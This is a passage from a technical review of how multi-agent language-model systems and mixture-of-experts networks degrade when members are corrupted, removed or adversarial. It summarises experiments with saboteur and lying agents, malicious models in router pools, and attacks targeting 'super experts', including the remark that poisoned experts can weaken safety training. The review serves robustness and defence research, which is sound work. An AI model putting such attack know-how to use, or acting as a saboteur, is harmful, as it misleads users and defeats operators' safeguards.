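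Magistrali and Shani call the group captured when at least 75% of the honest members' latest choices are dismissals for three rounds in a row. Their fitted model has only one stable level, so capture in it does not require a second stable state in which a group that has begun to dismiss everything keeps doing so. A second stable level would require *F* to have a slope above 1 somewhere, and its slope never exceeds 0.904. The adversaries raise the single stable level a little, and ordinary fluctuations then push the group over the threshold.

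A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. With six adversaries and six honest members, capture requires at least five of the six to dismiss. If each does so independently with probability 0.6, the chance is 23% in one round and 1.3% in three given rounds in a row. With a probability of 0.7, these figures rise to 42% and 7.4%. A shift of ten percentage points thus makes capture nearly six times as likely in any three rounds, and a long attack offers many chances. (Real rounds aren't independent, because the members remember earlier ones.)

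If there is only one stable level, the group should recover once the adversaries are gone. When the researchers replaced the adversaries with honest members after five or 30 rounds of attack, the group's average returned towards its earlier level. The group could still fluctuate after recovering, and in all four runs where the researchers removed the adversaries without replacing them, it later met the capture criterion again.

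Sharing honest members' reasons had mixed effects. In one scenario it made the group less responsive to adversaries but also more inclined to dismiss alerts to begin with, so adversaries captured it sooner. The forecasts used borderline scenarios, in which dismissing the alert wasn't clearly wrong. The experiments also used one small model that was explicitly told to conform, and the uncertainty range for the slope includes values above 1. A second stable state therefore remains possible, especially in other groups.

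### Limits set by arithmetic

A sudden collapse can also occur with hardly any persuasion. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play a coordination game called Stag Hunt. In the main version, five players each choose stag or hare. Stag scores 4 points if at least three players choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always scores 2. The researchers' software reverses the choices of corrupted players, both in the record that others read and in the result.

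If all five players choose stag, the software can reverse two choices and still leave the three that success requires. In general, if all *N* members try to contribute and success requires *M* contributions, the system can tolerate a corrupted share of up to

$$1-\frac{M}{N},$$

which is 40% here, the same as for a majority vote of five.

The group succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted player but in only 12% with four. With four corrupted, the players' original choices would have succeeded in 78% of rounds, so most of the collapse came from the reversals and a smaller part from players losing confidence in each other. The split isn't exact, because some of the original choices were already responses to false reports. Researchers need to record what each member chose, as well as what the system did, to find out why a degradation curve drops.

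### Teams that never agree

Some teams of models fail because they never reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each model in a group a starting number between 0 and 50. The models exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds, trying to agree on one of the starting numbers. No model had any reason to prefer a particular number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of four. Merely mentioning in the instructions that there might be adversaries reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

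The researchers then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest copies of the larger model. Agreement became even rarer, but the groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number. The researchers had told the adversaries to prevent agreement, so the experiment doesn't show that steering a group towards a false answer is hard.

An operator can see when a team of models has run out of time, and can then fall back on a vote or a single trusted model. A false answer that the team has accepted is harder to detect, because the team returns it just as it would a correct one.

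## Routing among experts inside one network

Models in a debate influence one another a few times per question, through text. The experts in a mixture of experts are sub-networks of a single model, and they influence one another at every layer and for every token, because each layer builds on the output of earlier ones. A selector over whole models can keep a query away from bad members entirely, but this is almost impossible inside one network because a single token passes through hundreds of experts. If the network keeps working, it is mostly because the sound experts' contributions outweigh the bad ones.

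### One layer, step by step

The network represents each token as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer updates this list. Attention comes first and adds information from earlier tokens. Call the result *u*, and let *x* be the same list rescaled to a standard size. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, set out the rest of the layer, which amounts to four steps:

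1. The gate multiplies *x* by a learned table of numbers *W* to get one score per expert, and turns the scores into positive weights *p*ᵢ that add up to 1.
2. It picks the set *T* of the *k* experts with the largest weights.
3. Each chosen expert computes an output *E*ᵢ(*x*), and the layer adds up these outputs, each multiplied by its weight.
4. The layer adds this sum to *u*, which gives the new hidden state *h*.

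In symbols,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{(Wx)_i}}{\sum_j e^{(Wx)_j}}, \qquad h = u + \sum_{i\in T} p_i\,E_i(x).$$

Keeping *u* in the total is called a residual connection, and it means that a bad expert adds something to the earlier layers' output but doesn't replace it. Many models also rescale the *k* chosen weights to add up to 1, and some have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the gate's scores.

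The gate computes its weights from the token alone, so overwriting an expert with random numbers does not change the weight the gate gives that expert for the same *x*. Similarly, keys made from training data still point to a member after it stops working.

### Removal, noise and misrouting

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, whose weights for some token are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The gate picks two experts and rescales their weights. The table shows what the layer adds to the hidden state when something goes wrong.

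| Event | What the layer adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.625 A + 0.375 B |
| The operator removes B, and the gate picks the next best | 0.77 A + 0.23 C |
| B doesn't respond, and the layer rescales the rest | 1.0 A |
| The layer skips B without rescaling | 0.625 A |
| B outputs noise, and the gate still picks it | 0.625 A + 0.375 noise |
| The gate sends the token to C and D | 0.75 C + 0.25 D |

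Removal takes three forms here, and in each the sum includes only outputs from trained experts that the gate ranked highly or fairly highly. A noisy expert, however, still contributes its full share of the sum. Misrouting can happen even when every expert works, if the gate chooses poorly. Noise that enters the hidden state in one layer may also cause misrouting by misleading the gates in later layers.

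### Exposure and dilution

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer. A token therefore makes 48 × 8 = 384 expert calls. If a share *f* of the experts is corrupted at random, the chance that a token avoids them all is about

$$(1-f)^{384}.$$

Corrupting 1% of the experts (*f* = 0.01) affects about 98% of tokens. Corrupting 0.1%, or six experts out of 6,144, affects about a third. In a pool of whole models where the selector picks one at random, corrupting 1% of the models would affect only 1% of queries.

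A full answer is even more likely to be affected than a single token. If the gate spreads tokens evenly, one bad expert processes one token in 16, so a 100-token answer will almost certainly include some tokens processed by that expert. Attention then passes those tokens' hidden states on to later tokens.

The damage can still be small, because few of a token's 384 calls go to bad experts. With 1% corrupted, the average is about four. Suppose all 384 contributions have the same size and point in unrelated directions, and replace a share *q* of them with noise of that size. The cosine similarity between the disturbed total and the original one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, is then

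$$\cos = 1-q.$$

That is 0.99 when *q* is 1% and 0.9 when it is 10%. Skipping the same contributions gives √(1 − *q*), or 0.995 and 0.95, so by this measure skipping them does about half as much harm as noise. The calculation leaves out attention and how later layers respond to the disturbance, which they could shrink or amplify. It suggests that the hidden state degrades gradually, although the predicted next token can still change suddenly when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

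Dilution works only if the noise is about as large as the other contributions. If one of the 384 contributions is noise 100 times as large as each of the others, the similarity drops to about 0.19. The weighted sum is a kind of mean, so its breakdown point is zero. In the extreme case, an expert returns an invalid number, which makes every sum containing it invalid. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) warned that one such expert could compromise the output of the whole network.

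### Losing experts to hardware failures

Ryabinin and Gusev faced this problem because they wanted to train large networks on volunteers' home computers, which they expected to fail often. In their system, Learning@home, each layer's experts run on different machines. If a chosen expert doesn't respond in time, the layer leaves it out and rescales the weights on the other chosen experts' outputs.

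Ryabinin and Gusev tested this on a small language model with 256 experts in 16 layers, where four experts process each token in each layer. With a failure rate of 10%, a token loses on average 6.4 of its 64 expert calls, and only about one token in 850 loses none. The model learned slightly better with the failures than without them. They attribute the improvement to an effect like dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network to keep it from memorising a small dataset.

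Such failures had occurred throughout the model's training, which the researchers expected to produce experts with overlapping skills. The result therefore doesn't show how a network trained without them would perform. The failures were also brief, with a different random tenth of the calls failing each time, whereas a permanently broken expert is missing for every token that would be routed to it.

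Companies that run large models can also lose experts permanently when hardware fails. In *ReviveMoE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a recovery method used at Huawei Cloud, where models run on hundreds of processors and a single failure can halt the whole system. Restarting a DeepSeek V3 installation took 83 seconds, and their method cut the interruption to about 10. When a processor fails and no copies of its experts exist, the method can set the lost experts' scores so low that the gate picks the next best ones. They tested DeepSeek V3 with between 1/64 and half of its experts missing, and found that losing up to 1/32 had little effect on accuracy. With 1/32 missing, nearly every token must have lost at least one of its preferred experts somewhere in the network.

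Other systems avoid the loss by keeping copies. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes idle replicas that take over as soon as a processor crashes. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) describes a system that also keeps a backup in ordinary memory in case every active copy is lost. These copies protect against crashes but not bad weights, because a copy of a corrupted expert is corrupted too.

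### Keeping the right quarter of the experts

If operators can choose which experts to lose, some networks can do without most of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained such a network with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. In ordinary training, every token can use any expert. In EMO's training, all tokens in a document must choose from one limited set *D*, made up of the *d* experts with the highest average weight over the document's *N* tokens:

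$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\right).$$

Tokens in a document are usually about the same subject, so the experts for that subject learn to work as a group. The training procedure draws the subset size *d* at random for each document, because a network trained with a single value of *d* did badly with subsets of any other size.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues took a few example questions on one subject, found the experts with the highest average weights for those questions, and deleted the rest. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy on that subject by about one percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about three. In an otherwise identical network with ordinary training, the losses were about 10 and 15 points. With no experts deleted, however, the EMO network scored slightly below the ordinary one on most tests.

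The ordinary network did worse because its experts had specialised in things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles, which occur in texts on every subject. It therefore needed experts from across the network to process a medical text. EMO's experts had specialisms closer to subjects such as health or politics, so it could answer a medical question without most of its other experts.

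Performance stays nearly flat, dropping one point after a 75% loss of experts, only when the deleted experts are well chosen. When Wang and colleagues kept randomly chosen experts instead, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as the subset shrank. Random failures would hit the needed experts as often as the others, and the examples used to identify useful experts can't repair a broken one.

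### Random and targeted deletion compared

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) compares random and deliberate deletion, with the number of experts held constant. The researchers wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. They added eight new experts to each layer of existing models and trained them so that text on a hazardous subject ran mainly through the new experts, while ordinary text used the old ones. They could then delete the new experts.

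Intern-S2 has 256 original experts and eight new ones in each layer. The full network answered 79.4% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Deleting the eight new experts from every layer lowered this to 64.3%. Deleting eight random original experts per layer instead left it at 78.9%, averaged over five random draws. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, were nearly the same after either deletion, at 82.3% and 82.4%.

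Each deletion removed about 3% of the experts, and no one could have distinguished the two using a general test. An operator who relies on such a test could therefore lose much of a network's ability in one subject without noticing.

The comparison also shows how hard it is to confine knowledge to a few experts. Guessing would give 25%, so the remaining network, at 64.3%, had kept most of what it knew about the subject, even after training designed to move that knowledge into the deleted experts. Jin and colleagues had to train the remaining parts further to lower the score to 29.6%. Deleting the experts most active on a subject would probably remove less knowledge from an ordinary network, which hasn't been trained to gather that knowledge in one place.

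### Sparse activation as a noise filter

None of these deletion experiments tests what happens when a bad expert stays in the network and keeps producing noise, leaving later layers to work with noisy hidden states. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) studied this kind of noise in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, but in their tests the experts are sound and the noise comes from outside them.

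In their simplified model, the input features fall into *m* blocks. Any given input has a signal in only one block but noise in all of them. A dense network, which uses all its parameters on every input, reads the noise in every block. A mixture of experts reads only the block that the gate selects. Suppose each block is a single feature and all blocks are equally common. If the signal has variance *s*² and the noise has variance *σ*², the smallest possible errors are

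$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad R_{\text{dense}} = \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{s^2/m+\sigma^2}.$$

With *s*² = 1, *σ*² = 0.1 and eight blocks, the errors are 0.09 and 0.44. The dense network does worse because it has to reduce its response to every feature to limit the noise, which also removes much of the signal.

The gap also appeared in a test with real networks. Without noise, a sparse image classifier got 84.8% of images right and a dense one got 84.3%. With the strongest noise added to the images, the sparse network got 59.7% right and the dense one got 46.6%. But the sparse network received images at a higher resolution, which may explain part of its lead. In a second test, Sun and colleagues added noise to the internal activations of a small language model and trained simple classifiers on them. A mixture of experts lost less accuracy than three dense methods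 on three datasets and more on the fourth.

The filter helps only while the gate selects the right block. Sun and colleagues also derived the errors for a disturbance strong enough to make the gate select the wrong one. In some of these cases the dense network does better, because it still uses the correct features, which the mixture of experts leaves out.

### Sending tokens to the wrong experts

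The harm from misrouting depends on how low the replacement experts rank for a token and how many of its experts are replaced. *HDA-MoE* (2026) deliberately introduces small routing errors to make a model faster. Its gate lowers the scores of experts on busy processors, so some tokens go to a slightly less suitable expert. Replacing a chosen expert with a lower-ranked one left the layer's output about 0.95 similar to the original, but replacing the token's top-ranked expert had a larger effect. For Mixtral, an older model with eight experts per layer, accuracy on four benchmarks never fell by more than 0.3 points and sometimes rose.

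Teng, Li and Wen (2026) went much further in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, replacing all of each token's chosen experts with experts from the middle of that token's ranking. The model's average loss per token rose from 3.187 to 7.249, equivalent to going from the uncertainty of choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among about 1,400. Every expert was intact, but no well-chosen contributions remained to dilute the poor ones.

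The researchers tried to make models more tolerant of such errors by training the weaker experts harder. Their method tracks the loss associated with each expert and gives more weight in training to experts with high losses. After this training, the same misrouting raised the loss from 3.182 to 7.071. The increase was 4.3% smaller than before, but the model was still as uncertain as if it were choosing among nearly 1,200 equally likely tokens.

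The training had clearer benefits under normal conditions, raising average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7% in a model with 10.3 billion parameters. Teng and colleagues also found that losses varied less from expert to expert. This smaller variation may help with small routing errors, which are more likely than the extreme case they forced. But the 4.3% improvement gives little reason to expect the training to protect against a gate that fails completely.

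### A few experts that the network can't lose

Dilution also fails if one expert matters far more than the others. Su and colleagues found such experts in every mixture-of-experts model they examined, and called them super experts. They made the network skip these experts whenever the gate selected them, without picking replacements. The table compares this with skipping the same number of random experts.

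| Model | Super experts | All experts | Intact | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 | 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning first | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

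The scores are averages over several benchmarks. The first three rows use mostly multiple-choice tests, on which a ruined model still gets many answers right by guessing. The reasoning tests mostly require the model to work out an answer, and performance on them collapses almost completely. Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 1.4% of the problems in MATH-500, down from 88%, and nearly always repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

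The super experts matter because their outputs are extremely large. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, and the highest value from any other expert was 63.5. These experts are in three early layers and respond mainly to the first token of a text. The residual connection carries their outputs through nearly all the later layers, where they make the first token an attention sink, a token that receives a large part of other tokens' attention regardless of its content. Models rely on attention sinks to keep their attention stable. When Su and colleagues skipped the super experts, attention to the first token fell by around 90%, which disrupted how the model processed every later token.

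Random tests can easily miss this weakness. Mixtral has one super expert among 256, so five tests that each remove one random expert have only a 2% chance of hitting it. DeepSeek V3 may have performed well after losing 1/32 of its experts because none of them was a super expert. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same base model as V3, and Su and colleagues found in other models that further training left the super experts where they were. If V3 therefore has the same ten super experts as R1, a random loss of 1/32 would miss all of them about 73% of the time. So one harmless processor failure doesn't show that the next will be harmless.

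The super experts also complicate defence against noise. An operator could cap the size of each expert's output to keep a single huge one from swamping the sum, but a cap low enough to contain a broken expert would probably also cut down the super experts' outputs.

An attacker with a copy of the model can target the super experts instead of picking experts at random. Their positions stayed the same across very different kinds of text, and Su and colleagues published a tool that finds them automatically. Attacks on experts can also be harder to notice than a collapse, and researchers have shown that poisoned experts can weaken a model's safety training. Operators can use Su and colleagues' tool to decide which experts to check and duplicate first, since verifying three experts takes far less work than verifying all 6,144.

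## What experiments show about the shape of the curve

The plateau and collapse derived from redundancy depend on assumptions about members and selectors that only experiments can check. Most published experiments compare a clean system with one that contains a fixed number of bad members. That gives two points on the degradation curve, which can rule out some shapes but can't show how performance changes between them.

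### One malicious model among six

The fullest comparison so far is *Among Us*, by Yang and colleagues. They trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in a different field, and added a sixth copy that was malicious. They ran the six models under eight collaboration methods on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

Two of the methods are routers, one built on a language model and one on a graph neural network, which learns from links between items. The graph router had the worst loss mentioned earlier, 35% of average performance. The language-model router lost at most 22%, and a method in which models revise their answers after feedback from the others lost at most 7%, slightly more than debate. The method that averages the models' scores for each next token lost no performance.

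The table breaks these results down by how the sixth model became malicious. Its figures come from the published scores on each dataset, which give slightly different averages from the ones above (33% and 19% for the worst router losses).

| Sixth model | Its average score alone | Language-model router | Graph router | Debate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompt | 55% | 0% | −3% | −3% | −2% |
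| Steered activations | 4.5% | −19% | −33% | −3% | −3% |
| Fine-tuned on bad answers | 45% | −9% | −14% | −6% | −7% |
| Reversed reward | 29% | −14% | −12% | −2% | +11% |

Hostile prompts did little harm because they barely made the model worse. The original Qwen model averages 57% alone, and the prompt told the malicious copy to answer wrongly only "from time to time". The result is therefore weak evidence that routers can withstand a model that keeps giving wrong answers on purpose.

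The steered model scored under 3% on eight of the ten datasets. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge it got 2.7%, although guessing would give 25%. Deliberate lying can't easily explain this. The original model gets 61% on that test, so a model with the same knowledge that lied on purpose would still pick the right option by accident about 13% of the time. The steered model must usually have failed to give a valid option, so it is the closest thing in this experiment to an untrained member. It damaged the routers most and did little damage to the systems in which models read one another's answers.

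If a selector picks one of six models at random, a worthless one can lower performance by at most a sixth. The graph router lost twice that, and the loss was uneven. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74% to 26%. On NLGraph, a set of puzzles about networks, it stayed at 36%, even though the steered model alone solved none of them. So the router probably almost never chose the steered model for the puzzles. For the mathematics problems, it either chose that model most of the time or began choosing uncorrupted models that were worse at mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because the original Qwen model solved only 33% of these problems. A record of the router's choices would show which explanation is right. Feng and colleagues used such a record to find that prompt routing sent over 80% of queries to the bad models.

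Averaging token scores looks safest, but Yang and colleagues tested it only with the fine-tuned and reversed-reward models. A model with extreme token scores could still dominate the average. The method also usually requires all the models to share a vocabulary. A method that merges the models' weights into one model also lost no performance on average, but it adds models in order of performance and keeps each one only if the result improves.

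### Bad models that raise the score

Adding a malicious model raised 60 of the 160 scores behind the table's last four columns. Many of these gains are small enough to be chance, but some aren't. In a second pool, made of five models from several developers, the graph router's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57% to 79% after Yang and colleagues added a model with a hostile prompt. The test had 1,000 questions, so the random choice of questions would explain a difference of only a few points.

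The added model probably didn't supply the extra right answers, since its counterpart in the first pool solved only 11% of these problems alone. More likely, the router divided the questions differently among the sound models once it had six models to choose from. If so, changes in the router can move the score by more than the effect under study. More questions wouldn't reduce this noise, but training the router several times would show how large it is. Yang and colleagues mark which losses are statistically significant, but they report no repeated runs.

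A control with an uncorrupted sixth model would also help. If the score swings just as much in that control, corruption isn't the cause.

### Supervisors that remove the bad model

Yang and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with supervisors, outside models that score each member's first answer and disable the lowest-scoring members. One supervisor was a language model acting as a judge, and the other was a reward model, trained to rate answers. Across all the remedies, including some without a supervisor, average performance returned to about 95% of the clean level. The two supervisors performed about equally well, and both did better than the other remedies. Recovery was weakest on CocoNot, a test of whether models decline requests they shouldn't fulfil, where it averaged 89% and fell to 75% in the worst case.

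These figures probably overstate how well the supervisors work. The reward model that served as supervisor had also provided the reversed reward for training one of the malicious models, so that model had learned to give the answers this supervisor rates lowest. But the independent judge did about as well, so this overlap can't explain the whole recovery.

A supervisor can also improve a system that was never under attack. In the feedback scheme, accuracy on a programming test was 64% with the clean pool, 56% after the steered model joined and 88% after the judge was added. Only 8 points of that 32-point rise can be recovery, because the clean pool scored just 64%. To measure how much the judge protects against the steered model, the researchers would have to run the clean pool with the same judge.

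Scoring first answers requires all six models to respond, which gives up the main saving of a router. The tests also had only one bad model to remove. When the number of bad models is unknown, the operator has to decide how many to disable, which is the same problem that makes trimmed means hard to set.

### Adding more bad models

Yang and colleagues gradually increased the number of malicious models under the graph router and debate, and performance generally fell. With five malicious models, the losses were 88% on CocoNot, 59% on GSM8K and 52% on TruthfulQA. If the five sound models stayed in the pool, half the pool was malicious, and choosing a model at random would have lost at most 50%.

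The first bad model can cause much of the damage. With a single steered model, the graph router's losses were already 73%, 65% and 34% on the same three datasets. The two sets of losses may come from different kinds of malicious model, so they don't form one curve, but they look more like an immediate collapse than a plateau.

Majority voting among a few models shows a plateau. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) corrupted up to four of five models and tested the vote on 72 mathematics and logic questions. The table separates the cases by whether the largest model, Llama 70B, was corrupted.

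| Corrupted models out of five | Accuracy with the largest model corrupted | Accuracy with the largest model sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 64% | 88% |
| 4 | 56% | 88% |

Accuracy falls most steeply between two and three corrupted models, where they become the majority, as the simple theory predicts. But the vote still got some answers right after that point, where the theory predicts complete failure, so some of the corrupted models must still have given right answers, or wrong answers too scattered to win. In a separate test with seven models, six of them corrupted, the vote got only 22% right.

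The identity of the corrupted models mattered almost as much as their number. With three corrupted, the two cases differed by 24 percentage points, more than three times the uncertainty from having only 72 questions. One possible reason is that larger models are better saboteurs. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) gave one model in a chain of programming agents harmful instructions and found that the damage grew with the model's size. The smallest models often failed the task even without sabotage, so sabotage could do little additional damage.

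*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) covers a wider range. It describes a system in which a router picks new agents, with different roles and tools, at every step of the reasoning. The researchers replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the agents at random with agents told to answer with a lie. They charted average accuracy over the benchmarks, which can hide a threshold because sharp falls at different fractions on different benchmarks can average out to a gentle slope.

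In another test, Wu and colleagues followed an earlier design and attacked one agent in five. They report that accuracy fell by 6.5% to 12.7% in systems with a fixed structure and by under 5% in earlier systems that adapt their structure to the task. Their own system's accuracy fell slightly less. Its router learns to favor agents whose outputs show little uncertainty, but an agent can also give a false answer with little uncertainty, so the loss may not stay low when a larger fraction of agents is attacked.

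Weak models do less harm to a team than models that give deliberately wrong answers. Quamar, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared teams of nine agents on two benchmarks. Nine copies of the strongest model averaged 85.1%, and replacing six of them with weaker models lowered the average only to 82.5%. Teams made up entirely of one of the weaker models averaged 67.9% and 80.0%. These results come from a single run, so the small gap between the top two teams may be partly due to chance.

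### Losing models one at a time

Removal tests are easier to interpret because a missing model adds no misleading output. The system in *Mixture of Thoughts* has seven models and uses three for each query. Removing any one of them lowered average accuracy on five tests from 60.5% to between 59.1% and 60.0%. The paper's text gives the average loss as 0.57 percentage points, but that is the smallest of the seven losses, and their mean is about 1.0. Removing the model with the best average score on its own caused the largest loss.

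A second test varied the number of available models from one to seven:

| Models available | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.2% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 38.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.1% | 46.5% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| Average of five tests | 60.5% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 54.1% | 53.1% | 50.5% | 45.2% |

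The mathematics row shows the pattern expected from redundancy. Two of the seven models solve about 70% of these problems alone, and the other five solve between 33% and 52%. Accuracy holds until the last strong mathematics model is gone, then drops by 30 points. Programming also has two strong models, but its score falls in two steps, apparently because the system lost them earlier and at different times. The average over five tests declines fairly smoothly and doesn't show the sharp drops in mathematics and programming.

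Where the drop occurs depends on the order in which models are removed. If models fail at random, the chance that both strong mathematics models are gone after *m* failures is *m*(*m* − 1)/42, which is 14% after three failures and 48% after five. Average accuracy over many random orders would therefore decline gradually, even if accuracy dropped suddenly in every run.

### A decline without a threshold

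*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, June 2026) found a gradual decline. Muthyam had a small language model answer 500 questions using retrieved passages. Each passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one.

As *f* rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3, the share of questions for which the system still had a passage from the right source fell in an almost exactly straight line, from 71.1% to 63.9% and then 56.1%. If only one retrieved passage comes from the right source, it survives with probability 1 − *f*, so the 71.1% at *f* = 0.1 should fall to 63.2% and then 55.3%. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, also fell steadily, from 0.548 to 0.485 and then 0.442.

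Muthyam corrupts passages after retrieval, so the selector can't avoid the corrupted ones, and few questions have a spare passage that could replace them. Without selection or redundancy, the theory predicts that performance declines in a straight line. The test stops at 30% corruption, so a later threshold is possible, but nothing in this mechanism would produce one. The random passages were also irrelevant rather than misleading, and false passages written to mislead could do more harm.

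### How to run a sweep

None of these experiments covers a large pool with retrieval-based selection and untrained members, where redundancy should help most. A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that does.

The experiment could use 100 members, ten for each of ten subjects. For each fraction *f*, the experimenter replaces that share of the pool with untrained models. Adding bad models to a fixed set of sound ones would also raise *f*, but it wouldn't remove any specialists, so it would test the selector but not the redundancy.

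The fractions of corrupted specialists tested should extend close to 1. With ten specialists per subject, a selector that relies on a short test should keep working well beyond *f* = 0.5, so a sweep that stopped at 40% would show a flat line and miss the collapse. *FedLNS* (2026), a study of shared training, uses fractions from 0 to 40% of 200 participants and reports the mean and spread over three random seeds. That range is reasonable for combining rules that must fail by the time half the participants are corrupted, but it is too narrow for this pool. Better choices would be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.

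Each fraction *f* of failed members needs to be tested with several random draws of which members fail. At *f* = 0.9, a given subject loses all ten of its specialists in about a third of draws, so a single draw shows the subject either working or ruined. Even twenty draws leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points for a single subject, and asking more questions can't reduce it. Plotting every draw along with the mean would show whether individual draws collapse suddenly while the average declines gradually.

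If members answer separately, testing many draws takes little computation, because the experimenter can record the answers of every sound member and every untrained member once and reuse them for any draw, selector or vote. Debates need new runs, because each answer depends on what the other members wrote.

The experimenter should also compare random failures with failures concentrated in one subject, and report the worst subject's score alongside the average, because the average can hide a loss in one subject.

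Experiments need to test untrained and adversarial members separately, because which kind does more harm depends on the system. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) simulates yes-or-no votes in which a member becomes wrong more and more often. A simple majority vote gets steadily worse. A method that learns a separate weight for each member does worst when the bad member's accuracy is close to chance. It improves again as that member becomes reliably wrong, because the member's weight turns negative and its false votes count as evidence for the correct answer. This works best with two options, since knowing that one of four options is wrong still leaves three.

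Experimenters also need to test every system at *f* = 0. When Quamar and colleagues corrupted three of nine agents, their method beat a rival by 5.8 points on one mathematics test and 4.3 on another. Without attackers, it beat the rival on the same tests by 6.5 and 5.6 points, though the teams may have been a different size. Its lead under attack may therefore come from higher accuracy in general rather than greater resistance to corruption.

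The number of questions in an experiment determines which curves it can distinguish. At *f* = 0.4, for example, a random pick is 60% accurate and a majority vote of 25 is 85% accurate. With ten questions, as in the test with six malicious members out of seven, a system with 60% accuracy gets eight or more right about 17% of the time, and one with 85% accuracy gets seven or fewer right about 18% of the time. With 100 questions and a dividing line at 74 correct answers, each system would be mistaken for the other less than 1% of the time.

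Detecting smaller differences takes more questions, but giving both systems the same questions helps. Suppose a clean system gets 400 of 500 questions right and a corrupted one gets 380. Compared only as percentages, 80% and 76% are too close to distinguish reliably. But if the corrupted system missed 25 questions that the clean one got right, and got right only five that the clean one missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* uses a paired test of this kind.

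On multiple-choice tests, the curve should not fall to zero when members only guess. Guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so a system that drops from 80% to 40% has lost 40 of its 55 points above chance, or 73%, even though its accuracy has only halved.
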